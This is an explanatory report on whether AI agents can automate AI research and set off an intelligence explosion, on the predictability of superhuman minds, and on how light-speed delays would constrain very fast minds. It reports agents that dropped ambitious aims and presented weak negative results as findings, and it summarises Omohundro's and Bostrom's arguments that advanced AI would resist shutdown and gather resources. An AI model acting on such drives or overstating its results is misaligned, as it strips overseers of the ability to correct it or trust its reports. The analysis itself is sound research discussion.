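AI agents do best when a computer can score their work. They have beaten human experts at speeding up the training of small language models, for example, because they can try a change, check the score and try again. It is harder to test whether an agent can choose a good hypothesis or recognise that an approach has failed.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, further credit for experiments and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers.

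The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers got a clear rejection, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed research directions much like those of the original researchers, then tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. They sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, never got an acceptance, and mostly responded to the reviews by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of the money unspent.

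Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. But they tested only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

In a well-known result on the other side, a paper by an automated system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop of another major AI conference in 2025. But it was the only one of its developers' three submissions to do so, and workshops generally accept papers more readily than main conferences. Even main-conference review is unreliable. NeurIPS twice ran an experiment in which two separate committees reviewed the same papers, and the results suggest that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if they were reviewed again.

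These results matter less for an intelligence explosion if most AI progress comes from tuning things that a computer can score, because agents that only do engineering could then keep the loop going for some time. Cunningham and colleagues consider this possibility and expect AI progress to speed up first in narrow abilities such as programming and mathematics. Those gains might never produce a system that learns efficiently in a new setting, although a narrow system could find a method for doing so by chance.

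### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to measure the loop. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up without any growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates by combining many tests into one score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

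They multiplied three numbers, and the acceleration sustains itself if the result is greater than 1:

1. The return to research, meaning how much faster algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort. Both research inputs and the efficiency of algorithms have roughly tripled each year, so they set this at 1.
2. The proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point. They had almost no direct evidence on this.
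3. The effect of better algorithms on the ECI, which they put at 6.5. At that value, a 15% improvement in efficiency adds about one point.

The second number has to exceed 15%, since 1 ÷ 6.5 is about 0.15. If one more point makes research 15% more productive, the extra research improves algorithms by about 15%, which is enough to gain another point. Below 15%, each gain produces a smaller one, and progress fades unless developers keep adding staff and computing power.

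To estimate the real figure roughly, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped programmers. If Anthropic's staff have since become four times as productive, each point has added about 9%. An average of 15% would require a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even a fourfold gain is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, each point added about 4%.

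On these numbers, the loop is too weak to sustain itself, but other published estimates can change that conclusion. The next table keeps the growth of research inputs at threefold a year and varies how quickly algorithms improve.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
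| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

At the highest estimate, a gain of 9% would be enough. But research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, given how much more computing OpenAI devotes to its coding agents, and that would raise the threshold again.

Averaging over 16 points also hides any recent change. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The average gain per point would still be 9%, but each of the last four points would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point is rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

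### What researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees agreed that AI could improve itself recursively, but disagreed about when. University researchers doubted explosive growth more than those at the leading companies did. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems for themselves, out of public view.

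This group doesn't represent the whole field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, whom they found by searching for papers on intelligence explosions and through personal contacts. People who think the idea is silly would have had little reason to spend an hour being interviewed about it. The interviews also took place before most of the rise in Anthropic's index.

In a paper published on 28 September 2026, Chan and colleagues conclude that the productivity gains from automation haven't reached the level that would trigger an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it. The group includes the neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They rely on Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's work for the return to research, with central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9 across three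 areas of AI research. If those estimates hold after full automation and nothing else slows progress, research would speed up tenfold within about a year and a half.

The threshold in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation falls to between 13% and 8% with returns of 1.2 to 1.9. So the two papers differ less on what AI systems do today than on how quickly research gets harder. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the speedup could fail if experiments need ever more computing power, and that the evidence on this is mixed.

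Pachocki predicted an AI "research intern" by late 2026 and a fully automated research system by 2028. By September 2026, OpenAI's systems were routinely completing research tasks that would take its staff days, according to a company report that GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises. That fits the first prediction, although Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that a system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

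Forecasters were more cautious in August 2025, when METR asked whether the growth rate of effective compute (computing power combined with algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. Experts gave a median chance of 20%, and people with strong forecasting records gave 8%. Clark's question is different, because a system could build its successor without making progress three times faster.

Another problem is that researchers define "intelligence explosion" differently. Field and colleagues told their participants that it means exponential growth in AI capabilities that eventually needs no human help. Chan and colleagues use it to mean years of progress in months, and Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean capabilities that reach infinity in a finite time. A researcher could therefore expect an intelligence explosion under the first definition, doubt it under the second and rule it out under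 the third.

### How to tell a runaway from steady growth

AI capability might rise faster because AI speeds up research, or because companies hired more people and bought more chips. Both could look the same on a chart of AI progress, so a test also has to account for the growth in staff and chips.

| What to observe | Steady exponential growth | Runaway growth |
|---|---|---|
| Progress when staff and computing power stop growing | no faster than before | keeps getting faster |
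| Research gain per ECI point | at or below the threshold | above the threshold |
| Time for algorithms to double in efficiency, with inputs fixed | constant or longer | shorter each time |
| Time from one generation of AI to the next | roughly constant | shorter each time |

The first observation would be the most convincing, but no leading company is likely to freeze its staff and computing power to find out. The last is the weakest sign of the four, since progress can accelerate for a while even if generations take equally long. It still matters because, as Ord's work shows, capability can reach infinity only if the time between generations keeps shrinking. Passing any of the tests once could also reflect only a temporary spurt, because the feedback may weaken when some input runs short.

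Li and colleagues calculated how soon an observer could tell a constant rate of improvement from a rising one. If the observer accepts a 5% chance of being wrong in either direction, the number of improvements needed is about

3.2 ÷ ℓ^(2/3)

where ℓ is the proportional increase in the rate after each improvement. In their illustration, which reaches infinity after about 17 months, a 1% improvement in capability raises the rate by about 0.39%. The observer then needs to see about 130 improvements, which takes between six and seven months. If improvements come in steps of 10%, about 29 are enough, but because they arrive less often, the observer has to wait about 11 months. Either way, a large part of the time before the explosion has gone.

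Real observers would take longer, because the calculation assumes that they see every improvement as it happens and already know both the starting rate and how fast it would rise in a runaway. It also isn't clear what should count as an improvement. For example, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October 2026, and three of them were withdrawn a day later because of a sign error.

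AI companies could answer some of these questions with experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of staff and computing power to see which limits progress. They also propose a randomised trial of how much a more capable model raises productivity. A company could give half its researchers a new model while the rest kept the old one, then compare the gain in productivity with the difference between the two models' ECI scores. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

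Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring regular reports on the pace of AI progress, the share of research contributions that come from AI, and how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on how much companies spend on running AI for research. Without that data, nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the recent progress comes from AI systems getting better at research and how much comes from running more of them.

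## Can anything be known about minds beyond our own?

People can check a forecast of when superhuman minds will arrive by waiting for the predicted date. Forecasting what such minds would do afterwards is a more basic problem, because people largely cannot foresee the detailed actions of a mind smarter than their own. But they may still be able to predict some things about superhuman minds from the laws of physics, from competition, and from the means that almost any goal requires.

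### The opaque wall

Vinge met this problem early in his career. His story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is about a chimpanzee with computer-amplified intelligence, and the obvious sequel was about the first amplified human. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it. *Vingean uncertainty* quotes the start of Campbell's letter: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

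In his 1993 essay, also online as *The Singularity*, Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set their wildest fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to an unknowable near future. Vinge himself could offer only analogies, such as the rise of humankind, for what would happen a month or two after the singularity.

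Reason's *Superhuman Imagination* reports that many leading science-fiction writers had become unwilling to speculate more than 20 years ahead, whereas earlier favourites such as *Dune* were set thousands of years in the future. This is weak evidence that the future is unknowable, since novelists, unlike forecasters, need characters whom readers can understand. In a July 1998 post to the Extropians list, one contributor distinguished between failing to predict the future and failing to imagine what it might be like. Nobody in 1898 could have predicted 1998, but Vinge worried that people couldn't even imagine the possibilities. The contributor thought people could imagine plenty of them, and could probably understand whatever happened if someone explained it.

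### What the argument proves

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* gives a precise version of the argument, using Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose you could predict, without a machine's help, exactly where Deep Blue would move in any position.
2. You could then make those moves yourself.
3. So you would play at least as well as Deep Blue.
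4. But you play worse than Deep Blue, so you can't predict all its moves.

The argument is valid, but it doesn't rule out predicting some of a stronger player's moves. Even a beginner can see that if you take Deep Blue's queen and it can take yours in return, it probably will. The argument also applies only to problems too complicated for perfect play, which excludes noughts and crosses.

A reader commenting on the Arbital page points out that, in principle, anyone could predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its program with pencil and paper. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so someone who took a minute over each would need about 380 years to reproduce one second of its search. A move that took Deep Blue three minutes would take nearly 70,000 years. Even then, the person might not learn why the move was good.

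Yampolskiy (2019), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, claims to prove a general version of the argument, that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take to achieve its objectives. His claim still allows rough predictions, and precise ones that are only sometimes right.

### Predicting the winner

As a chess program gets stronger, people become less able to predict its moves but more confident that it will win. With Elo ratings, you can estimate a player's expected score without looking at the board. A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect about 91% of the available game points, and one rated 800 points above can expect about 99%.

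*Vingean uncertainty* uses an imaginary machine called RandomBlue to explain how we can predict who will win a game without being able to predict the moves. Suppose the chess computer Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a 5% chance. RandomBlue picks its moves at random with those same chances. Your forecast for the next move is the same for both machines, but you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If only one move in 20 is good enough, RandomBlue's chance of finding 40 such moves in a row is about one in 10⁵². Deep Blue does much better because it searches for moves that help it win.

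You would also react differently to a surprising move, because one from RandomBlue would probably be a blunder, while one from Deep Blue would probably mean you had missed something.

You can predict that Deep Blue will win at chess because you know its goal and the rules that limit it. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice can't imagine everything a modern chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. A superintelligence acting in the wider world would have no fixed list of legal moves, and people might not know its goal.

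### Finney's butterfly

Many people compare humans trying to understand superhuman minds to insects trying to understand humans. Hal Finney replied, in a post preserved by Finney and colleagues, that this comparison needs more care. Insects may not understand anything, so their failure to understand people proves little. But a butterfly's instincts contain a rough model of the world that lets it find flowers and avoid predators. Finney asked whether this model also applies to people.

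Finney (1998) concluded that people could expect to draw some simple conclusions about how superhuman minds would behave, even if the mental life of those minds was far beyond anything people could imagine. He compared this to a butterfly's understanding of humans, which he thought worked fairly well for the few things that matter to a butterfly. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, and some humans do try to catch them. Lice and cockroaches have thrived alongside people while understanding nothing about human society.

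The example is less reassuring than Finney suggested. Butterflies evolved to avoid large animals over millions of years, but people have had no such experience of superhuman minds. A butterfly's instincts can also help it dodge a net, but they don't protect it from some of the worst dangers people create, such as a farmer ploughing up its meadow or spraying it with insecticide.

People have an advantage over butterflies because they can reason about dangers they have never met. Hanson argued that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly.

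### Vinge's position in 1998

For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did. In his reply, Vinge noted that the commenters most often criticised his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. In earlier conversations, people had more often doubted that machines could equal human minds.

Vinge thought his milder claim, that progress would become harder to understand, remained very credible. His intuition still favoured the strong form, but he admitted having no "killer argument" against Hanson. He also found it increasingly plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind would be no deeper than a human's, and would rely on vast unconscious processes for its ideas. Such a creature would be a lot like a person with extraordinarily good intuition, which is fairly easy to imagine.

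Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" was stopping many thoughtful people from considering what might come after the singularity. Vinge agreed that such speculation was legitimate. He wrote in the posts of Finney and colleagues that his idea left entirely open what the later world would be like, and that he liked to speculate about it, usually after admitting he had no business doing so. He told Hanson that in a soft takeoff such speculation would be a matter of life and death, presumably because people would still have time to act on it.

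### What physics rules out

No mind, however clever, can do what the laws of physics forbid. If nothing can travel faster than light, a superintelligence can't either, and we can know this without knowing its goals. Mathematics sets limits too. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop.

People can sometimes discover new limits without new experiments. In 1982, physicists used principles known since the 1920s to prove that no device can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state.

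Physics limits what superhuman minds can do, but leaves open what they will choose to do. Today's physics could also be wrong or incomplete. In his reply to the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, Vinge suggested that some supposedly immutable barriers "may simply be misconceptions on our part".

We can be more confident that a superintelligence couldn't create energy from nothing than that it couldn't find a better power source than any we know. The second claim assumes that we already know the best sources of energy, and a similar assumption misled the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin. In 1862, he calculated that the Sun had probably shone for less than 100 million years, but it is about 4.6 billion years old. Thomson was right that energy is conserved and that the Sun therefore needed a source of it, but he didn't know about nuclear fusion.

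### What competition selects

Finney suggested that Hanson's reasoning from selection and evolution might offer a way to reach simple conclusions about superhuman minds. If many agents copy themselves, the copies inherit their makers' traits, and agents with certain traits make more copies than others, those traits will become more common, whether or not anyone wants them to. A type of agent that begins as one in a million and grows 1% faster than the rest in each generation will be in the majority after about 1,400 generations.

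This lets us predict what most agents will be like after a long competition without knowing what any of them thinks. Hanson and others have used the same reasoning to argue that civilisations will spread through space.

The prediction fails if competition ends. A civilisation might become what Bostrom calls a singleton, with a single decision-making power at its highest level. If it had no rivals, it could keep even very wasteful habits. Several powers could achieve the same result through an enforceable agreement to limit competition. Selection also needs variation, so it would stop if all agents were identical and corrected every error in their copies.

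Selection does not always favour intelligence. Bacteria have existed for billions of years, and Vinge remarked that they arguably still rule the Earth. The most successful descendants of superhuman minds might likewise be simple things that copy themselves quickly.

### What almost any goal requires

Different goals often require the same means, just as travellers with very different destinations all need money. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems with almost any goal would therefore tend to protect themselves, acquire resources, improve themselves and keep their goals from changing, unless their designers took care to prevent it. In his view, even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off, because it couldn't win any games afterwards.

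In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom developed what he called the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with different final goals converge on the same means. He also argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If so, people can't infer a superintelligence's goals from its intelligence alone, but they may still be able to predict some of what it will need to achieve them.

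Energy, money and continued existence are useful for many different goals because an agent that has them can reach more outcomes. For example, an agent might have to choose between two doors, one leading to a single outcome and the other to a choice of nine. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, there is a 90% chance that it will prefer the door with nine.

*Vingean uncertainty* uses similar reasoning to recognise intelligence from what it builds. Suppose explorers found a giant alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. They could guess that its builders wanted to move energy efficiently, even if they didn't know what the energy was for.

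The 90% figure depends on all ten outcomes being equally likely to be the favourite. Real designers don't choose goals at random, and an agent built to want the single outcome would ignore the other door. Some goals also need few resources, so having more would help little. If gathering them took effort or started a fight, the agent might be better off without them.

Even when the thesis is right, it doesn't lead to detailed predictions. Bostrom warned that an agent might pursue the usual means in ways people wouldn't think of. Superintelligences would still want resources, but perhaps not the ones people expect. Vinge suggested, for instance, that they might prefer the surface of a neutron star because it allows higher data rates.

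The thesis also assumes a stable agent with something to protect. Vinge expected superhuman minds to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to grow or shrink to fit the problem. It is hard to say what self-preservation would mean for a mind that did this every hour.

### How to judge claims about the far future

Bostrom pointed out that people might also know a superintelligence's goals because they had designed it well or copied it from a human brain. That knowledge could help them predict what the earliest superhuman minds would do, much as Deep Blue's programmers knew it would try to win. It is less useful for predicting a civilisation millions of years old, unless its members have kept their original goals.

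A good way to assess a claim about the far future is to ask which of the three grounds it rests on and whether anything undermines that ground.

| Ground | What it can support | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical law | what no mind can do | wrong or incomplete physics |
| Selection | what most agents will be like after long competition | a singleton, an enforced agreement or perfect copying |
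| Convergent means | what most agents will try to get or protect | unusual or easily satisfied goals, or minds without a stable identity |

A claim that rests on none of these, such as a description of the art that superhuman minds would enjoy, is only a possibility. Many other claims need more than one ground. Physics alone is enough to argue that a civilisation could capture all the light of its star. Arguing that it will also requires a reason to think that it would want so much energy. Arguing that most of the energy in use will eventually belong to such civilisations may require selection as well. If each of these three steps had a 70% chance of being right, given the ones before it, the whole argument would have about a one in three chance of being right.

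## How would very fast minds experience distance, and could they stay linked?

Nothing travels faster than light, so the faster a mind thinks, the longer it waits, in its own time, for news from elsewhere. For a mind running a million times faster than a human's, a message to the other side of the Earth takes most of a subjective day. Some writers conclude that fast minds would have to be small, that their societies would split into isolated communities, and that no single power could govern them. Simple physics supports the limit on size, but the claims about society are weaker because they depend on how often minds need an answer and whether they would agree to slow down.

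### The subjective speed of light

Light travels about 300,000 kilometres in an ordinary second. A mind with a speedup factor of *k* has *k* seconds of thought in that time, so in one of its subjective seconds light covers only

300,000 km ÷ *k*

Every delay becomes *k* times longer for the same reason. The table gives one-way delays, so waiting for a reply takes twice as long.

| | Human speed | 1,000 times | A million times | A billion times |
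|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside time per subjective year | 1 year | 8.8 hours | 32 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| Distance light covers in a subjective second | 300,000 km | 300 km | 300 m | 30 cm |
| Delay across a city (30 km) | 0.0001 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 1.7 minutes | 28 hours |
| Delay to the far side of the Earth (20,000 km) | 0.07 seconds | 1.1 minutes | 19 hours | 2.1 years |
| Delay to the Moon | 1.3 seconds | 21 minutes | 15 days | 41 years |
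| Delay to the nearest star | 4.2 years | 4,200 years | 4.2 million years | 4.2 billion years |

These are the shortest possible delays. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018), a study of how faster computing affects economies and governments, gives the speed of signals in optical fibre as about 70% of the speed of light. A cable to the far side of the Earth would therefore add about 40% to the delay.

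To a mind running a million times faster than ours, light would seem only a little faster than an airliner does to us. Someone strolling past would move about five millimetres in a subjective hour, and a three-second sentence would seem to last five weeks.

Some computers already work at speeds where a few kilometres matter. In *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, the engineer Keith Henson quotes a talk about firms that trade shares by computer. Firms on Wall Street were eight millionths of a second behind rivals who had moved closer to the building where the main cables enter New York. Light travels 2.4 kilometres in that time. To a mind a million times faster than ours, the rivals' lead would feel like eight seconds.

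### Slow computers and dim light

A fast mind would find its tools slow as well. To a mind a million times faster than a human's, a processor that runs at two billion cycles a second would seem to run at only 2,000. A program that took half a minute to compile would seem to take nearly a year. A faster chip wouldn't necessarily help, because if the mind moved onto the same kind of chip, it would speed up too, and the computer would seem as slow as before.

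For a mind running a million times faster than a human brain, an internet connection of a billion bits a second would deliver 1,000 bits per subjective second. That is slower than a modem from the early 1990s, and would be too slow for video but tolerable for text. A book-length text file of one megabyte would arrive in a little over two subjective hours, sooner than most people could read it. The mind could also avoid much of the waiting by keeping copies of the software and documents it needed on its own hardware. If it wrote one book every subjective year, it would publish a million books in a calendar year.

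Sandberg points out that the world also looks dim to a fast observer, because less light arrives during each glance. Suppose a camera pixel receives ten million photons a second. At 30 frames a second, it collects about 330,000 per frame. At 30 million frames a second, it collects an average of one photon every three frames, and the picture is mostly noise.

Moving a body would be just as awkward. Many physical systems respond in a time proportional to their size, so a faster mind needs a smaller body to feel in control of it. In *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), a book about an economy of brain emulations ("ems"), a mind running at 1,000 times human speed has a body about a millimetre tall. At a million times human speed, the same rule gives a body the size of a bacterium. Hanson expected most ems to work and relax in virtual reality, where their surroundings can respond at their speed.

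### How large can a fast mind be?

A mind can't act as a unit if its parts take too long to hear from one another. Suppose it has to bring all its parts together within a time *t*, measured subjectively. In outside time it has only *t/k*, so even if its signals travel at the speed of light *c*, its greatest possible width is

width = *c* × *t* ÷ *k*

People take roughly a tenth of a second or more to combine what they see, hear and decide. Light travels about 30,000 kilometres in a tenth of a second, so a mind running at human speed could be that wide, more than twice the width of the Earth. *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) gives the same limit for a human-like mind made of software.

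The right value for *t* depends on how tightly the parts have to work together. Sandberg compares systems by dividing their size by the distance a signal travels in one basic step of processing. A brain is about ten centimetres across, its signals travel at about 100 metres a second, and a nerve cell takes about a thousandth of a second to fire. The ratio is therefore about 1, meaning that a signal can cross the brain in about the time one cell takes to fire. An electronic mind with the same ratio could be only a hundredth as wide as the first limit allows.

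| Speedup factor | Width if parts must combine within 0.1 seconds | Width if signals must cross within 0.001 seconds, as in a brain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 km | 300 km |
| 1,000 | 30 km | 300 m |
| A million | 30 m | 30 cm |
| A billion | 3 cm | 0.3 mm |

A mind that runs ten times faster can be only a tenth as wide, so it has a thousandth of the volume and room for a thousandth as many parts of the same size. Beyond some point, speeding up a mind means making it simpler, unless engineers can also shrink its parts.

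A mind's memory could be made very small. Sandberg cites an estimate that molecular storage could hold 5 × 10²¹ bits in a cubic centimetre. If each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses needed ten bits, the data would fit in a cube 0.06 millimetres wide. Even the smallest size in the table leaves room for that, though the mind would also need processors and a way to get rid of heat.

Sandberg also suggests how a mind might be much larger than these limits. In people, fast low-level systems handle most perception and movement, and slower high-level ones step in when needed. We seem to take credit for actions that lower levels began several hundred milliseconds before we were aware of them. A larger mind could have more such levels. Its top level would think slowly but experience itself as acting in real time, because the faster levels below would handle most tasks.

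This is plausible, but such a mind would have no single speedup factor. If it were as wide as the Earth, its smallest parts might run a million times faster than a brain, but any thought that involved all of it would take at least a few hundredths of a second, which is roughly human speed. In some ways it would resemble a large company, whose staff answer customers in seconds while the board takes months to change strategy.

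### When several minds become one

Minds that are close together could exchange more information than speech can carry. In his 1993 essay, Vinge predicted that strongly superhuman minds would communicate at widely varying bandwidths (amounts of information per second), some far higher than those of speech or writing. He thought this would undermine our notion of a separate self, and suggested there might be rules for telling self from others by the bandwidth of the connection. He also doubted that the classical ideas of good and evil would fit such a world, because they assume isolated, unchanging minds connected only by low-bandwidth links.

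The bandwidth idea has some merit, but bandwidth can't be the whole test. About 200 million nerve fibres join the two halves of a human brain, while two people in conversation exchange a few dozen bits a second. Yet surgeons have cut these fibres in some patients with severe epilepsy, and Sandberg mentions such cases as evidence that a mind can still experience itself as one. Two data centres that copy files to each other have enormous bandwidth but no shared self. It presumably also matters whether each side can use the other's signals directly in its own thinking, and how soon those signals arrive.

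Geoffrey Hinton has described a way for digital minds to share what they learn without talking. It works because copies of a neural network have exactly the same connections:

1. Engineers make many identical copies of a network and give each one different data.
2. Each copy works out how its weights should change in response.
3. The copies exchange these changes, average them and all apply the result.
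4. They are identical again, and each has learned from data that only the others saw.

Hinton has compared this to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it. People can't share knowledge this way because no two brains are wired the same, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another's brain. They have to put what they know into sentences instead. At 39 bits a second, a speaker would need about 13,000 years to recite the weights of a network with a trillion 16-bit weights. That figure overstates the advantage of digital minds, since many of those bits carry little knowledge, but it shows why Hinton thinks they could learn from one another far better than people do.

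Brain emulations might not share this advantage. Hanson assumes that nobody understands the brain well enough to make more than a few small changes to an emulation, and he treats merging minds as a departure from his main scenario. He expects emulations to do most of their work through "spurs", copies made at the start of a working day that stop running or retire by the end of it. Using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three, but without merging, the other copies don't gain what a spur learns from its task.

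Distance limits even Hinton's method. Sending a trillion 16-bit weights over a link that carries a trillion bits a second takes 16 seconds, which is six subjective months for copies that run a million times faster than people. In that time, each copy may learn so much that changes worked out for its earlier version no longer suit it. Distant copies could send less, such as a summary of their results, but that is much how people communicate.

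### Would distance pull societies apart?

For most of history, new words and customs arose in each place faster than they could spread to others, so dialects drifted apart and became separate languages. The telegraph, telephone and internet reduced delays until people on opposite sides of the world could talk almost normally, and cultures began to mix faster than they split. If people thought a million times faster but their messages travelled no faster, the delays would feel long again, and cultures might go back to splitting faster than they mix.

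Keith Henson's essay assumes that people in conversation won't tolerate more than two subjective seconds between a remark and its answer. At a millionfold speedup, the speed of light then limits them to being 300 metres apart. He imagines a hollow sphere 300 metres wide, deep in the ocean to keep it cool, with about 28 million minds on its surface, each in a ten-centimetre cube. Each further tenfold increase in speed cuts the sphere's width by a factor of ten and its population by a factor of 100, so a community running 100 million times faster than us would have only about 2,800 members.

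The population depends heavily on the cubes forming a single layer. A solid ball of the same width would hold 14 billion minds. Some of Henson's delays are also wrong. He puts the wait for a reply from the far side of the Earth's orbit at 2,169 subjective years and doubts that one state could last with such delays. The correct figure is 63 years, which is still a very long time to wait for instructions, but short enough that a person could live to receive them.

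In his blog reply *Henson On Ems*, Robin Hanson objects that ease of conversation has never mattered that much to the size of societies. People shared cultures when messages took weeks, and many different cultures remain now that messages are almost instant. City size has depended more on how far people can commute in an hour. He agrees that emulations might organise some groups around the distance over which they can talk easily, but he expects important interactions on larger scales too.

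The table of delays supports Robin Hanson here, at least for distances on Earth. At a millionfold speedup, a message across the planet and its reply take 37 subjective hours, far quicker than the post in any ancient empire. At a billionfold speedup, they take just over four subjective years. That is longer than the three years Ferdinand Magellan's expedition was out of touch, which Keith Henson uses as an example of long separation.

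Languages usually take many centuries to drift so far apart that their speakers can't understand each other. In 1,000 subjective years, two minds on opposite sides of the Earth could complete more than 200,000 rounds of letter and reply at a millionfold speedup, and over 200 at a billionfold. A millionfold mind would wait 8.5 million subjective years for a reply from the nearest star, and shared customs would be unlikely to survive that delay. Some people infer that fast civilisations would turn inward and ignore the stars.

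How much the delay matters depends on what the minds are doing together. Suppose each one thinks for *T* subjective seconds before it answers, and a message takes *d* seconds of outside time to arrive. Compared with two humans who face no delay, their exchange runs faster by a factor of

*T* ÷ (*T/k* + *d*)

Even for infinitely fast minds, the factor is only *T/d*. If two minds on opposite sides of the Earth think for one second before each remark, as in a committee meeting, their conversation can go at most 15 times faster than ours. With a minute of thought before each message, the limit is 900 times. But if each side works alone for a subjective year before it reports, minds with a millionfold speedup lose only about 0.2% of their time to waiting, so a worldwide research programme organised this way could run at almost full speed.

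Communities also need enough bandwidth to keep up with one another. If Keith Henson's sphere of 28 million minds had outside links that carried 10¹⁵ bits a second, each member would have about 36 bits per subjective second, close to the rate at which speech conveys information. Members could share what they received, so a book would have to arrive only once. At a billionfold speedup, a cable carrying 80 trillion bits a second would seem as slow as an old dial-up connection, though it could still carry the information in about 2,000 voices. Communities could send each other their most important ideas, but most of what happened in one place would never reach the others.

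### How fast would minds choose to run?

These calculations take the speed as given, but a mind that runs a million times faster needs about a million times as much computing, and Robin Hanson argues in his blog post that most emulations couldn't afford it. Keith Henson expected people to speed up as far as they could because quick thinking attracts partners. Hanson replies that emulations reproduce by copying, so competition would favour those that spent less on sex appeal.

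In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects emulations to typically run at about 1,000 times human speed, with costs roughly proportional to speed over a wide range. He also thinks the emulation economy would double every few weeks. At 1,000 times human speed, three weeks last 57 subjective years, about as long as a career, so slower workers would see their jobs change before they retired.

Distance discourages higher speeds. Emulations can meet comfortably in virtual reality if signals go back and forth within their reaction time, which is about a tenth of a second at human speed. At 1,000 times human speed, they can be up to 15 kilometres apart, so one dense city can hold everyone they need to meet. At 8,000 times, the limit falls to about two kilometres, and the area they can reach is 64 times smaller.

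Hanson therefore expects most emulations to live in a few very dense cities, as he also told MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy. They would usually meet virtually rather than travel, because a half-hour trip across town would take three subjective weeks at the typical speed. City centres would hold faster minds and work that depends on frequent contact, but the very fastest minds would often live on the outskirts, perhaps because they work alone. Hanson expects typical speeds to rise at first and fall later, which makes sense if growing cities put more people beyond easy reach.

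Minds that often talk to each other have good reason to run at the same speed, so Hanson expects speeds to clump at a few standard levels, each about eight times faster than the one below. Different levels might occupy different parts of a city. Faster minds would also have higher status, so the levels would resemble social classes. Sandberg adds that the slowest participant sets the pace of any conversation, so fast minds would be tempted to avoid slow ones. A mind at 8,000 times human speed would wait eight subjective seconds for each subjective second that a neighbour at 1,000 times spent thinking. On this view, a difference in speed could separate neighbours more than distance separates people who think at the same rate.

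The details depend on Hanson's strong assumptions that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, and that ordinary AI is less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive. The second assumption looks doubtful, given how far AI has come without anyone emulating a human brain. His reasoning about costs and delays holds up better, because it applies to any minds that people can copy and run at different speeds.

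### Slowing down to stay in touch

Minds that can change speed don't have to experience long waits. A mind that sends a question to the Moon could pause itself until the answer comes, and no subjective time would pass. It could also run slowly for a conversation with a distant friend, then speed up again for work. It would still miss opportunities while paused or slowed, because others could go on thinking in the meantime.

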